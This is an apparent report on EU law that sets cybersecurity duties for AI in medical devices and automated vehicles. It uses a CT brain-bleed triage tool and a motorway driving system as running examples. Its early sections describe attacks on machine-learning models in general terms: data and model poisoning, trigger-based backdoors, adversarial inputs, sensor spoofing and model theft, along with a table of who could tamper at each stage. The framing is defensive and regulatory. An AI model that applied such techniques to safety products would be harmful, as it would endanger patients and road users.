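# Cybersecurity obligations for AI in medical devices and automated vehicles under EU law

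## How AI in safety products works and how it can be manipulated

European Union law requires the makers of medical devices and motor vehicles to protect the artificial intelligence (AI) in their products against tampering. The broadest statute is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended in July 2026. It sets safety, data and security requirements for AI systems in certain "high-risk" classes. Each industry also has its own laws. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (MDR) covers medical devices, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood. UN Regulation No. 155 (UN R155), which EU vehicle approval requires, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

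Almost all the AI at issue is machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its core is a model, which consists of a large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. An attacker can tamper with the examples, the weights or the input without changing the program, so ordinary software security covers only part of the problem.

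### A brain-scan reader and a motorway driving system

Two products serve as examples throughout. The first is software that flags suspected brain bleeds on CT scans, the cross-sectional X-ray images hospitals take after a head injury or suspected stroke. The scanner sends its images over the hospital network to an archive, and a copy goes to the software, which runs on a hospital server or in the maker's cloud. The software standardizes the images' size and brightness, and its model then computes a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a bleed. If the score passes a threshold, the patient moves to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan and can find a bleed the software missed, but possibly later, and delay matters a great deal with a brain bleed. A false alarm moves other patients down the list.

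The other product is a driving system that takes over steering, braking and acceleration on motorways, so the driver can do other things until it issues a takeover request. Cameras record lane markings, signs and the shapes of objects. Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, and lidar measures distance from reflected laser pulses. Models turn each sensor's data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a step called perception. Fusion software merges the lists, planning software picks a path, and control software sends commands to the steering and brakes. This process repeats many times a second, and nobody reviews its output before the car acts on it. The car also has a radio link to the manufacturer's servers, which deliver updates and collect recordings.

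### From data to use

The maker of the CT software begins by collecting scans from partner hospitals; the carmaker sends out test cars and stores what their sensors record. People then label the material. Radiologists mark which scans show a bleed, and contractors draw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians in road images. Write x<sub>i</sub> for a scan, y<sub>i</sub> for its label, θ for the weights and f<sub>θ</sub>(x) for the model's output. Training is a search for the weights that make the average error over all n examples as small as possible:

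θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here L, the loss, measures how far the output is from the label. Developers seldom start training from scratch. They commonly take a model that someone else has trained on general images and continue training it on their own data. They test the result on examples held back from training, package the weights in a file, and install it on the hospital server or the vehicle's computer. In use, the model processes new inputs, some of which may be sent back to the maker to train the next version.

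*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI model's life into training and deployment stages. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, labels, weights or code. After deployment, an attacker may be able to alter inputs, or only to submit queries and read the answers. Who has such access depends on the stage.

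| Step | An outsider could | A supplier could | An insider could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | plant altered images in a public dataset | deliver scans or road recordings with false content | swap files in the maker's data store |
| Labelling | break into the labelling platform | mark bleeds as normal | change labels after the final check |
| Training | publish a tampered pre-trained model | ship a training library with malicious code | edit the weights or the training program |
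| Testing | steal the test data | provide test data without the difficult cases | delete failures from the results |
| Installation | replace the model file on a weakly protected server | load an altered file during integration | approve a tampered release |
| Use | alter a scan in transit or a sign at the roadside | misuse remote maintenance access | change the alarm threshold |

### The kinds of attack

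*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If someone relabels a few hundred scans of small bleeds as normal, training will fit the model's weights to those labels, and the finished software will tend to miss small bleeds. Vassilev and colleagues describe another form, "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the examples and the victim's own staff label them.

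*Model poisoning* is tampering with a pre-trained component that a maker then builds into a model. For example, a carmaker might download an image-recognition model whose publisher has adjusted the weights so that it often misses motorcycles. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the weights. This includes attacks on federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. A dishonest participant can send in harmful updates.

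Either kind of poisoning can leave behind a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The CT software might read every scan properly except those with a small bright mark in one corner, which it would always pass as normal. Tests on ordinary scans would not reveal this, because those scans lack the mark. However, the attacker has to both plant the behaviour and get the mark onto a patient's scan.

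An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, without tampering with the model or its training data. A few stickers on a speed-limit sign might cause a driving system to misread the limit, while any human driver would still read it correctly. Medical images also contain many values that an attacker could alter. A single CT slice typically has 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 values, and changes too slight for the eye to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large shift in the model's score.

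*Sensor spoofing* means feeding a sensor false signals so that it reports things that are not there or misses things that are. A roadside laser could send pulses that a car's lidar registers as reflections, making the car brake for an obstacle that does not exist. Cameras, radar and satellite positioning can also be manipulated, according to Highways News' *Connected cars’ security issues highlighted in new report*. Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness in the model, spoofing corrupts the measurement before the model receives it, so even a perfect model would receive false data.

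*Theft of data or models* can be as simple as copying a file from a server. A competitor or an attacker could also imitate the CT model by submitting many scans through the product's normal interface and recording the scores. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method cannot produce an exact copy, but that it can produce a different model with similar performance. Such a copy is often used to prepare further attacks, since an attacker who knows a model's design and weights can attack it more effectively. Queries can also leak training data. For example, if the answers show that a certain person's record was in a study of patients with a rare disease, the attacker learns that person's diagnosis.

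The AI Act names most of these attacks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Act's high-risk requirements into individual obligations and traces data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial input, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of model flaws to Article 15(5). Sensor spoofing is not listed separately there.

### Accidents, attacks and code that runs as written

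*Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2024) points out that a cyberattack could make an insulin pump that uses AI malfunction and endanger its wearer. A worn part or a programming error could do the same. Engineers treat accidental faults as a safety problem and deliberately caused ones as a security problem, and the two require different evidence. *New Cybersecurity Requirements for Medical Devices in the EU* (Biasin, Yaşar and Kamenjašević, 2023) describes safety and cybersecurity as related but distinct, and records doubts about whether safety rules are suited to security problems.

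The doubts are reasonable because safety engineering relies on how often failures occur. Suppose the CT software misses 5 of every 100 bleeds in testing. That rate holds for patients who arrive by chance, with scans like those in the test. An attacker who can choose how to alter a scan will look for the conditions under which the model fails and reproduce them every time, so the 5 per cent rate no longer predicts how often the software will miss a bleed.

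A search for a bug may also find nothing. Suppose again that the alarm threshold is 0.5, and that a properly trained model would give a certain scan with a bleed a score of 0.93. A poisoned model gives it 0.08. Every line of the program runs as written, and because 0.08 is below 0.5, it raises no alarm. The fault is in the weights, which are millions of numbers that no reviewer can read the way they read code. A digital signature on the model file does not help either, because it confirms only that the file is the one the maker released, and the maker unknowingly released a poisoned model. With an adversarial example, even the weights are sound, and the only problem is the input, which looks normal.

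### How the products reach the market

An outside body usually examines these products before sale, but the type of body differs between medical devices and vehicles. For all but the lowest-risk medical devices, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, reviews the technical documentation and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then declares conformity and puts the CE mark on the device.

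Cars go through type approval. The carmaker presents a vehicle type to a national approval authority, a testing organisation called a technical service carries out the checks, and the authority certifies the type. The carmaker may then sell every vehicle that matches it throughout the EU. UN R155 adds an audit of the company, in which the carmaker must show that it has a cyber security management system (CSMS), a set of processes for handling cyber risk. Establishing which of these laws apply to a given product, and how the AI Act fits in, requires some legal analysis.

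### What has happened so far

Attackers hit medical technology companies repeatedly in 2026. A Thai news report from September, posttoday's *ปี 2026 ไซเบอร์โจมตี MedTech* (2026), counted at least ten victims and said some attacks affected patient care. Intruders had access to Medtronic's corporate network between 13 and 19 April and may have taken names, US social security numbers and health information. The company says the attack did not affect the function or safety of its devices, according to SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026). In August, an attack on Boston Scientific disrupted ordering and shipping, as Zipp (2026) reported from the company's securities filing in *Boston Scientific’s ordering, shipping disrupted in cyberattack*. The same month, Cook Medical disclosed that a scam had let an outsider into some of its systems, though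 its operations were running normally, according to Kelly (2026) in *Cook Medical discloses cyber incident stemming from a scam*.

In October 2026, a cybersecurity issue led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Using news reports and announcements, the Health Management Academy counted 65 times since 2022 that cyberattacks on hospitals disrupted patient care (Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). A patient with a brain bleed loses time when an ambulance is diverted, as they would if software failed to flag their scan, but an attacker can cause the diversion without knowing anything about AI.

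In the best-known attack on a car, in 2015, researchers remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and interfered with driving functions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). In November 2026 it emerged that hackers could have unlocked the doors and started the engines of all the internet-connected vehicles of two large carmakers. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* attributes this to login credentials written into the software and a multi-factor login that attackers could bypass, both since patched.

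Many of the weak points now lie outside the car. Researchers in Gothenburg examined 413 flaws in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024 and found more than a third of them in external apps and services, nearly three times the share in earlier studies. InternetUA's *Найрозумніші функції вашого автомобіля відкривають двері для хакерів* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the location data of some 800,000 Volkswagen Group cars was exposed online because a supplier had not protected its cloud credentials. Upstream, a company that sells vehicle security, analysed 494 publicly reported attacks and other automotive incidents from 2025, according to WardsAuto.

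The publicly known causes of the 2025 and 2026 cases are ordinary ones, such as a scam or a poorly protected password. No published account describes anyone manipulating the AI in a medical device or road vehicle outside research in those two years. Evertiq's *Forskare varnar* (2026) reports that the Gothenburg researchers warn of manipulated AI in cars, but as a risk rather than something they had observed.

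Biasin and colleagues, in their chapter on AI medical devices, knew of no successful poisoning attack. The NIST taxonomy, which covers a wider range of AI, describes three cases in which people tried to poison a system. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's filter, and someone fed a malware-detection service variants of a ransomware family so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. A CT model whose weights stay fixed between releases is not exposed to this kind of attack, at least until the maker retrains it on scans from the field.

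Attacks using altered inputs have a longer record, and many are crude. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with deepfakes. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

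It is hard to say how much reassurance device makers and carmakers can take from their own clean record. Boston Scientific did not disclose what kind of attack it had suffered, according to TechRadar's *Boston Scientific says cyberattack is causing a ‘global disruption’*, and victims in general have little reason to publish details. Attacks may also go unnoticed. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the software missed will normally attribute the miss to the software's known error rate, and the scan alone may not show whether someone caused it deliberately.

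## Deciding which EU rules apply to a product

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is itself a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The manufacturer then has to check where Annex I of the Act lists the product's sector law, because this determines whether the high-risk requirements apply to the manufacturer directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, changed parts of this test and postponed its application.

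### AI systems and safety components

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after release but need not, so a model with fixed weights counts. The definition excludes software that only executes rules people wrote for every step, such as an alarm that sounds whenever a patient's temperature passes 38 degrees. Besides machine learning, the definition covers some expert systems, which draw conclusions from a stored body of knowledge, and the 2026 amendment's list of AI types includes a code for them.

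AI sold as a device in its own right, like the CT software, is itself the product. AI inside a larger product is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them.

The European Parliament and Council wanted to narrow the concept. In recital 7, part of the amendment's explanatory introduction, they state that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that user assistance, performance optimisation, automation and convenience are not safety functions. A new Article 6(1a) applies this to AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of such functions. Article 6(1b) limits this considerably, because AI still falls within the concept if its failure would endanger health and safety. A carmaker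 therefore cannot take a motorway driving system out of the high-risk class by selling it as a convenience.

The definition of a safety component covers malfunctions whatever their cause, so its plain wording includes those caused by an attacker. It works less well for security when a harmless part gives access to a dangerous one, as the entertainment system did in the 2015 Jeep attack. An AI feature that recommends music in such a system would probably not be a safety component, since nobody gets hurt when it fails. The carmaker has to address attacks through that feature under vehicle cybersecurity law instead.

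### Which products need an outside assessment

Article 6(1) also requires that the product's sector law make a third-party conformity assessment compulsory, meaning a check by someone other than the maker. Under a new Article 6(1c), assessments required solely for reasons other than health and safety do not count. For example, a wristband that needs an outside check only because it uses the radio spectrum does not become high-risk under Article 6(1).

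Which rules apply to a medical device depends on its risk class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to reform the device laws, describes the MDR's four classes as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR assigns software to these classes based on the harm that relying on it could cause.

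| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
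| Any other medical purpose | I |

Most medical AI is intended to inform diagnosis or treatment, so Rule 11 leaves little of it in class I. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body. If the AI is itself the device, it then meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk. If the AI is part of a larger device, the manufacturer can still show that it is not a safety component, as with a feature that sorts finished scans for billing. Such features are uncommon in equipment that diagnoses or treats people. Under the IVDR, classes run from A to D, and the manufacturer needs a notified body from class B upwards.

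Makers of class I devices declare conformity themselves, so their AI is usually not high-risk. However, a notified body examines class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments, but only for those aspects. Article 6(1) contains no exception for partial assessments, so read literally, it could make a class I AI app with a measuring function high-risk. A maker in that position should ask its national authority early.

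High-risk status neither raises a device's MDR class nor creates a duty to involve a notified body. The 2026 amendment confirms that where a sector law lets makers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they keep that option as long as they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The MDR does not offer this option for devices in class IIa or higher, so this rule helps makers of other products more than it helps the maker of the CT software.

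The test depends on the device's risk class, not on how easily someone could attack the model. Two apps could contain the same pre-trained component with the same backdoor, and only the one in the higher risk class would have to meet the AI Act's security requirements.

For cars the answer is simple, because type approval is itself an assessment by a third party.

### Section A and Section B

The MDR and IVDR are listed in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so the products they cover must directly meet the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer does not need a second certificate, because under Article 43(3) the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the assessment the MDR already requires.

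Not every notified body will be able to assess high-risk AI. Those designated under the MDR may do so for now if the designating authority has checked certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 2026 amendment introduces codes that define what each body may assess. The maker of the CT software would look for a body whose codes cover both medical devices and AI that processes images and video.

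Vehicle law is in Section B, which has a very different legal effect. Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 8 to 15, are not among these provisions, so a carmaker whose driving system is high-risk has no duty under Article 15. Article 6(1) classifies systems as high-risk. Article 60a lets member states permit tests in real traffic, under a plan agreed with the authority, to see whether a system would meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Most of Articles 102 to 112 amend sector laws, and the last two deal with older systems and reviews of the Act. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test programmes known as regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the sector law has taken up the AI requirements.

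The AI Act's high-risk requirements can reach cars only through later vehicle rules. The Act amended Regulation (EU) 2018/858, on type approval, and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on vehicle safety, to require the Commission to take those requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. The Commission can adapt the requirements to vehicles, and the provisions set no deadline. In recital 27, the European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Until then, the duty to secure a car's AI comes from vehicle law, mainly UN R155.

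Section B can be stricter, as it is for machinery. The 2026 amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, but it also obliges the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. Unlike carmakers, makers of industrial robots therefore know that the requirements will come and when.

### Dates, and the exception for older models

| Date | What happens |
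|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force, and the changes to vehicle law begin to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with Section A laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for delegated acts that limit duplicate duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to products under Annex I |
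| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The original date for Annex I products was 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council justify the extra year by saying that standards and national authorities were late. The new date falls at a busy time for notified bodies. According to the European Commission, 51 of them work under the MDR, and the transitional periods for older medical devices end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the risk class.

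Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market on the date of application, until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If the maker of the CT software lawfully sells the first copy of a version in July 2028, it can keep selling that version for years without meeting the new requirements. The MDR still applies in full, including its security duties.

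Makers have an awkward incentive to leave a model alone, because doing so keeps the exemption, while redesigning the model to make it more resistant to manipulation may lose it. Much will depend on what authorities regard as a significant change. The amendment sets no threshold, and retraining on a few thousand new scans with the same program is harder to classify than replacing the whole model.

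The measures due in August 2027 should reduce duplication for Section A products. Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify where a sector law already gives equivalent or better protection, and to limit the matching AI Act duties there. It can limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The overall level of protection must not fall, and Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period. The MDR requires information security in general terms but does not mention data poisoning or adversarial examples, so it would be difficult to justify removing those parts of Article 15. The duties on risk management and record-keeping are more likely to be limited. Separate guidelines will explain how a company can build the AI Act's risk and quality procedures into its existing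 ones.

### Why the Cyber Resilience Act does not help

Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers and smart locks. It excludes products to which the MDR, the IVDR or Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 applies. The legislators considered that these laws already deal with cybersecurity, for cars through UN R155, and did not want to regulate the same product twice. The NIS2 Directive, which sets security duties for organisations such as hospitals, applies separately.

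A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its essential requirements is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. This rule has been in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act from the start, and the 2026 amendment repeats it in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the CT software's maker has to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 directly, even if it voluntarily meets every requirement of that Act. The rule would not currently help carmakers, because Article 15 does not bind them.

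Accessories need a separate check. A phone app that only displays a car's charging level, or a program that helps a hospital schedule scans, may fall outside the sector law and therefore under the Cyber Resilience Act. This check matters because the Gothenburg researchers found many automotive flaws in external apps and services.

### The dispute over moving medical devices to Section B

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023. A small part of the proposal would move both laws to Section B. The Commission had found that the two laws made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It expects the whole reform to save €3.3 billion a year.

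Parliament tried to make the change sooner by amending the AI Act. It backed the change by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. A first round of final talks with the Council failed on 28 April, according to MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association. A compromise reached overnight on 6 to 7 May left medical devices in Section A. Industrial AI did get an exemption, which MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes to sustained pressure from Germany.

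The remaining route is the reform of the device laws. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. A warning about exemptions from the AI Act, issued that day by the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, suggests that the committee also kept the move to Section B. The committee's vote is not Parliament's final position.

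Health ministers in the Council agreed on the device rules on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In Germany, *MDR-Reform*, a statement from the pharmaceutical industry association Pharma Deutschland, welcomes improvements but criticises the continuing duty to recertify products. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* also acknowledges progress but warns of safety gaps if independent bodies check less. Medical devices remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text and that text takes effect.

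The industry's main argument is that separate AI rules would duplicate existing ones. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association says a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful check for patients, and it makes the same case for glucose monitors that use AI. It argues that one law should deal with the risk to the patient because that risk comes from the device as a whole.

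Some health professionals are also frustrated with certification. In a position paper on the reform, the European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) finds the process too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and for devices that hospitals develop themselves. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, voted 191 to none, with four abstentions, to welcome the Commission's plan to simplify the rules. These are reasons for a lighter procedure, which the legislators could also create within Section A.

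Testing bodies fear a loss of protection. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that medical devices could leave the AI Act as a by-product of the wider reform. The association has a financial interest in the outcome because some of its members earn money as notified bodies, as does MedTech Europe, whose members would save money under the opposite solution.

The duplication argument is weaker for cybersecurity than for clinical evidence. Article 43(3) already provides for a single procedure, and the AI Act adds requirements for risks that device law addresses only in general terms. The European Parliament and Council list third-party attacks among these risks in recital 37. A clinical study of the pathology software would show how often it misses a tumour on ordinary slides but would not reveal a backdoor.

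Whether Section B would weaken security depends on what replaces the AI Act's requirements and how soon. If the reform obliged the Commission to write them into the MDR by a fixed date, as the legislators did for machinery, patients would lose little. If the Commission only had to take them into account, as for cars, there could be a gap of several years. Gilbert, an observer quoted by Medical Device Network, supports bringing the AI rules into the MDR but expects a "disorderly transition" first. Preparing for Section A seems prudent for a manufacturer with a product due in 2028, since much of the evidence would be useful under either arrangement.

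### Three products

The class I example is an app that helps people conceive by predicting their fertile days from temperature and cycle data. Under the MDR, products that support conception are medical devices, so the app is one even though app stores would list it under wellness. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, where the national authorities meet, places such apps in class I.

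| | CT software | Fertility app | Motorway driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes | Yes, if it uses a trained model | Yes |
| Role of the AI | The product itself | The product itself | Safety component of the car |
| Outside assessment? | Yes, by a notified body | No | Yes, through type approval |
| High-risk under Article 6(1)? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Section of Annex I | A | A | B |
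| AI Act's high-risk requirements | Direct, from 2 August 2028 | None | Only through later vehicle rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The *CT software* informs decisions about a condition that can kill, which suggests class III. Its maker could argue that it belongs in class IIb because it only reorders the radiologist's reading list. Both classes require a notified body, so the result under the AI Act is the same either way.

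The date in the table is uncertain because Annex III also covers triage systems for emergency patients, and the rules for Annex III apply eight months earlier, from 2 December 2027. Software that moves suspected bleeds to the top of the list in an emergency department could fall under that heading. Under the 2026 amendment, such a product follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the amendment does not specify which date applies. If public hospitals count as public authorities, which is debatable, versions already in use that are intended for them would also have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changed.

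The *fertility app* is not high-risk under the AI Act, but its maker must still support the AI literacy of its staff under that Act and meet the MDR's general safety and information security requirements. A small change in the maker's claims can change the classification. If the maker also claims that the app prevents pregnancy, the app becomes a contraceptive device in class IIb, needs a notified body and is high-risk. A step counter with no medical purpose is not a medical device, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to it, in full from 11 December 2027.

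The *motorway driving system* is high-risk because its failure would endanger people in and around the car. If it goes on sale in 2029, the approval authority will apply the vehicle rules in force then. If the Commission has not added the AI requirements to those rules by that time, the carmaker will have to comply with UN R155 and the rest of vehicle law, but will not have to prove compliance with Article 15.

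## What the law requires of AI in medical devices

The maker of the CT software must meet the MDR's security rules now and, from August 2028, also those in Article 15 of the AI Act. Unlike the MDR, Article 15 specifies the attacks on AI that a maker must deal with.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The July 2026 amendment left Article 15 unchanged. Schnitzer and colleagues count eight requirements in it, of which six concern AI-specific risks, one the maker's processes and one its documentation. The European Commission's official online copy, *Article 15*, has a short summary above the text. Makers should work from the text, because the summary has no legal force and replaces "shall be as resilient as possible" with "should be resilient".

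*Paragraph 1* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figures. Under Article 8, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, roughly what competent makers can achieve at the time. A product that sent patients home based on its own reading would have to reach a much higher level than the CT software, which only reorders a list that a radiologist will read anyway.

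Paragraph 2 tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. It does not name cybersecurity, although the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" could cover it. Paragraph 3 requires the maker to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the robustness and cybersecurity for which the maker has tested the system, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them.

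*Paragraph 4*, which deals with accidents, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. The CT software might receive a scan with missing slices, or images from a new scanner that differ slightly from the training data. The maker must take technical and organisational measures, and may use backups or fail-safe plans. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to ways of checking them, proposes stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, monitoring for shifts in the data, and fault injection in a realistic environment.

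The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs can influence later inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that models with fixed weights can also suffer from feedback loops, and that paragraph 1 may then require the maker to act. Suppose the CT software's maker retrains the model every year on scans that hospitals send back, and hospitals mostly send back the scans it flagged. Bleeds that the software missed would rarely enter the new training set, so the next version would probably miss them too. An attacker who hid one kind of bleed from the software for a year could therefore weaken the next version without altering the training data directly.

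*Paragraph 5* first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Read literally, this wording excludes the maker's own employee who changes labels after the final check, because an employee is not a third party, and the theft of a model, because copying a file alters nothing. The end of the paragraph covers most of what this wording leaves out. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (which extract information about the model or its training data) and model flaws, without limiting who the attacker is.

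### What a maker must do about each attack

Makers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the listed attacks. The article doesn't define these verbs, but their meaning is fairly clear in the earlier example, where someone relabels a few hundred scans of small bleeds as normal.

- *Prevent:* the maker restricts who can change a label.
- *Detect:* a second group of radiologists re-reads a random sample of the scans.
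- *Respond:* the maker halts the release, or warns hospitals if they already use the model.
- *Resolve:* the maker retrains the model on clean data, which requires an untouched copy of the scans and labels.
- *Control for:* the radiologist's own reading of every scan limits the harm from an attack that gets through.

"Control for" is the least certain of these. A maker that relies on the radiologist also has to consider Article 14, on human oversight. Schnitzer and colleagues find requirements there concerning automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A radiologist who has come to trust the list may look less carefully at a scan near the bottom.

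The duty applies "where appropriate", but Nolte and colleagues conclude that makers must still assess the training data, pre-trained components, model and inputs individually. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device makers, has similar wording. Under that standard, a requirement marked "as appropriate" applies unless the company can justify leaving it out. On that reading, the maker must consider every attack on the list and give a reason for each one it leaves out. A company that trains its model from scratch has a good reason to omit measures against poisoned pre-trained components. The maker of the CT software could hardly justify omitting measures against adversarial examples, because the scans travel through a hospital network that the maker does not control.

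Measures must also suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues read this as acknowledging that complex models cannot withstand every attack, since nobody can foresee them all and attackers adapt to defences. The maker must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Paragraph 5 distinguishes "AI specific vulnerabilities" from vulnerabilities in general. To tell them apart, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the model is replaced by a program with rules written by experts. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. Pixel changes that shift the CT model's score would be specific to AI by this test, while a default password on the hospital server would not, although the maker still has to fix it. Under Recital 76, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should also take the underlying IT infrastructure into account, because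 attackers may exploit it as well as the training data or model.

### Risk management and training data

Article 9 requires the maker to maintain a risk management system throughout the product's life, set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, and test the product against them. Because an ordinary error rate does not predict the result of an attack, the maker also needs a threshold for the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended error. That rate is meaningful only with a description of what the attacker could see and change.

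Article 9 allows makers to balance the Act's requirements against each other, which may be necessary with AI. According to Nolte and colleagues, some researchers have found that training a model to withstand altered images makes it less accurate on ordinary ones, though others believe that a maker can have both. If the maker of the CT software faces this trade-off, it has to decide how many more missed bleeds in everyday use it will accept in return for protection against an attack that may never happen, and it should record its reasoning in the risk file.

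Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Relabelled scans are errors, so a maker that follows Article 10 carefully may find them. Clean-label poisoning is harder to catch this way, because the labels are correct and the proportions of age groups, scanner types and bleed sizes are unchanged. A poisoned dataset can pass the usual quality checks, so Article 15 has to apply to the data as well.

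Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council inserted in 2026, could make data poisoning harder to investigate. It exceptionally allows makers to use sensitive personal data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If someone suspects poisoning after that, the data will no longer be available to examine. A maker that relies on this exception should therefore check the data for tampering before deleting them, and keep the results.

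### The security duties already in the MDR

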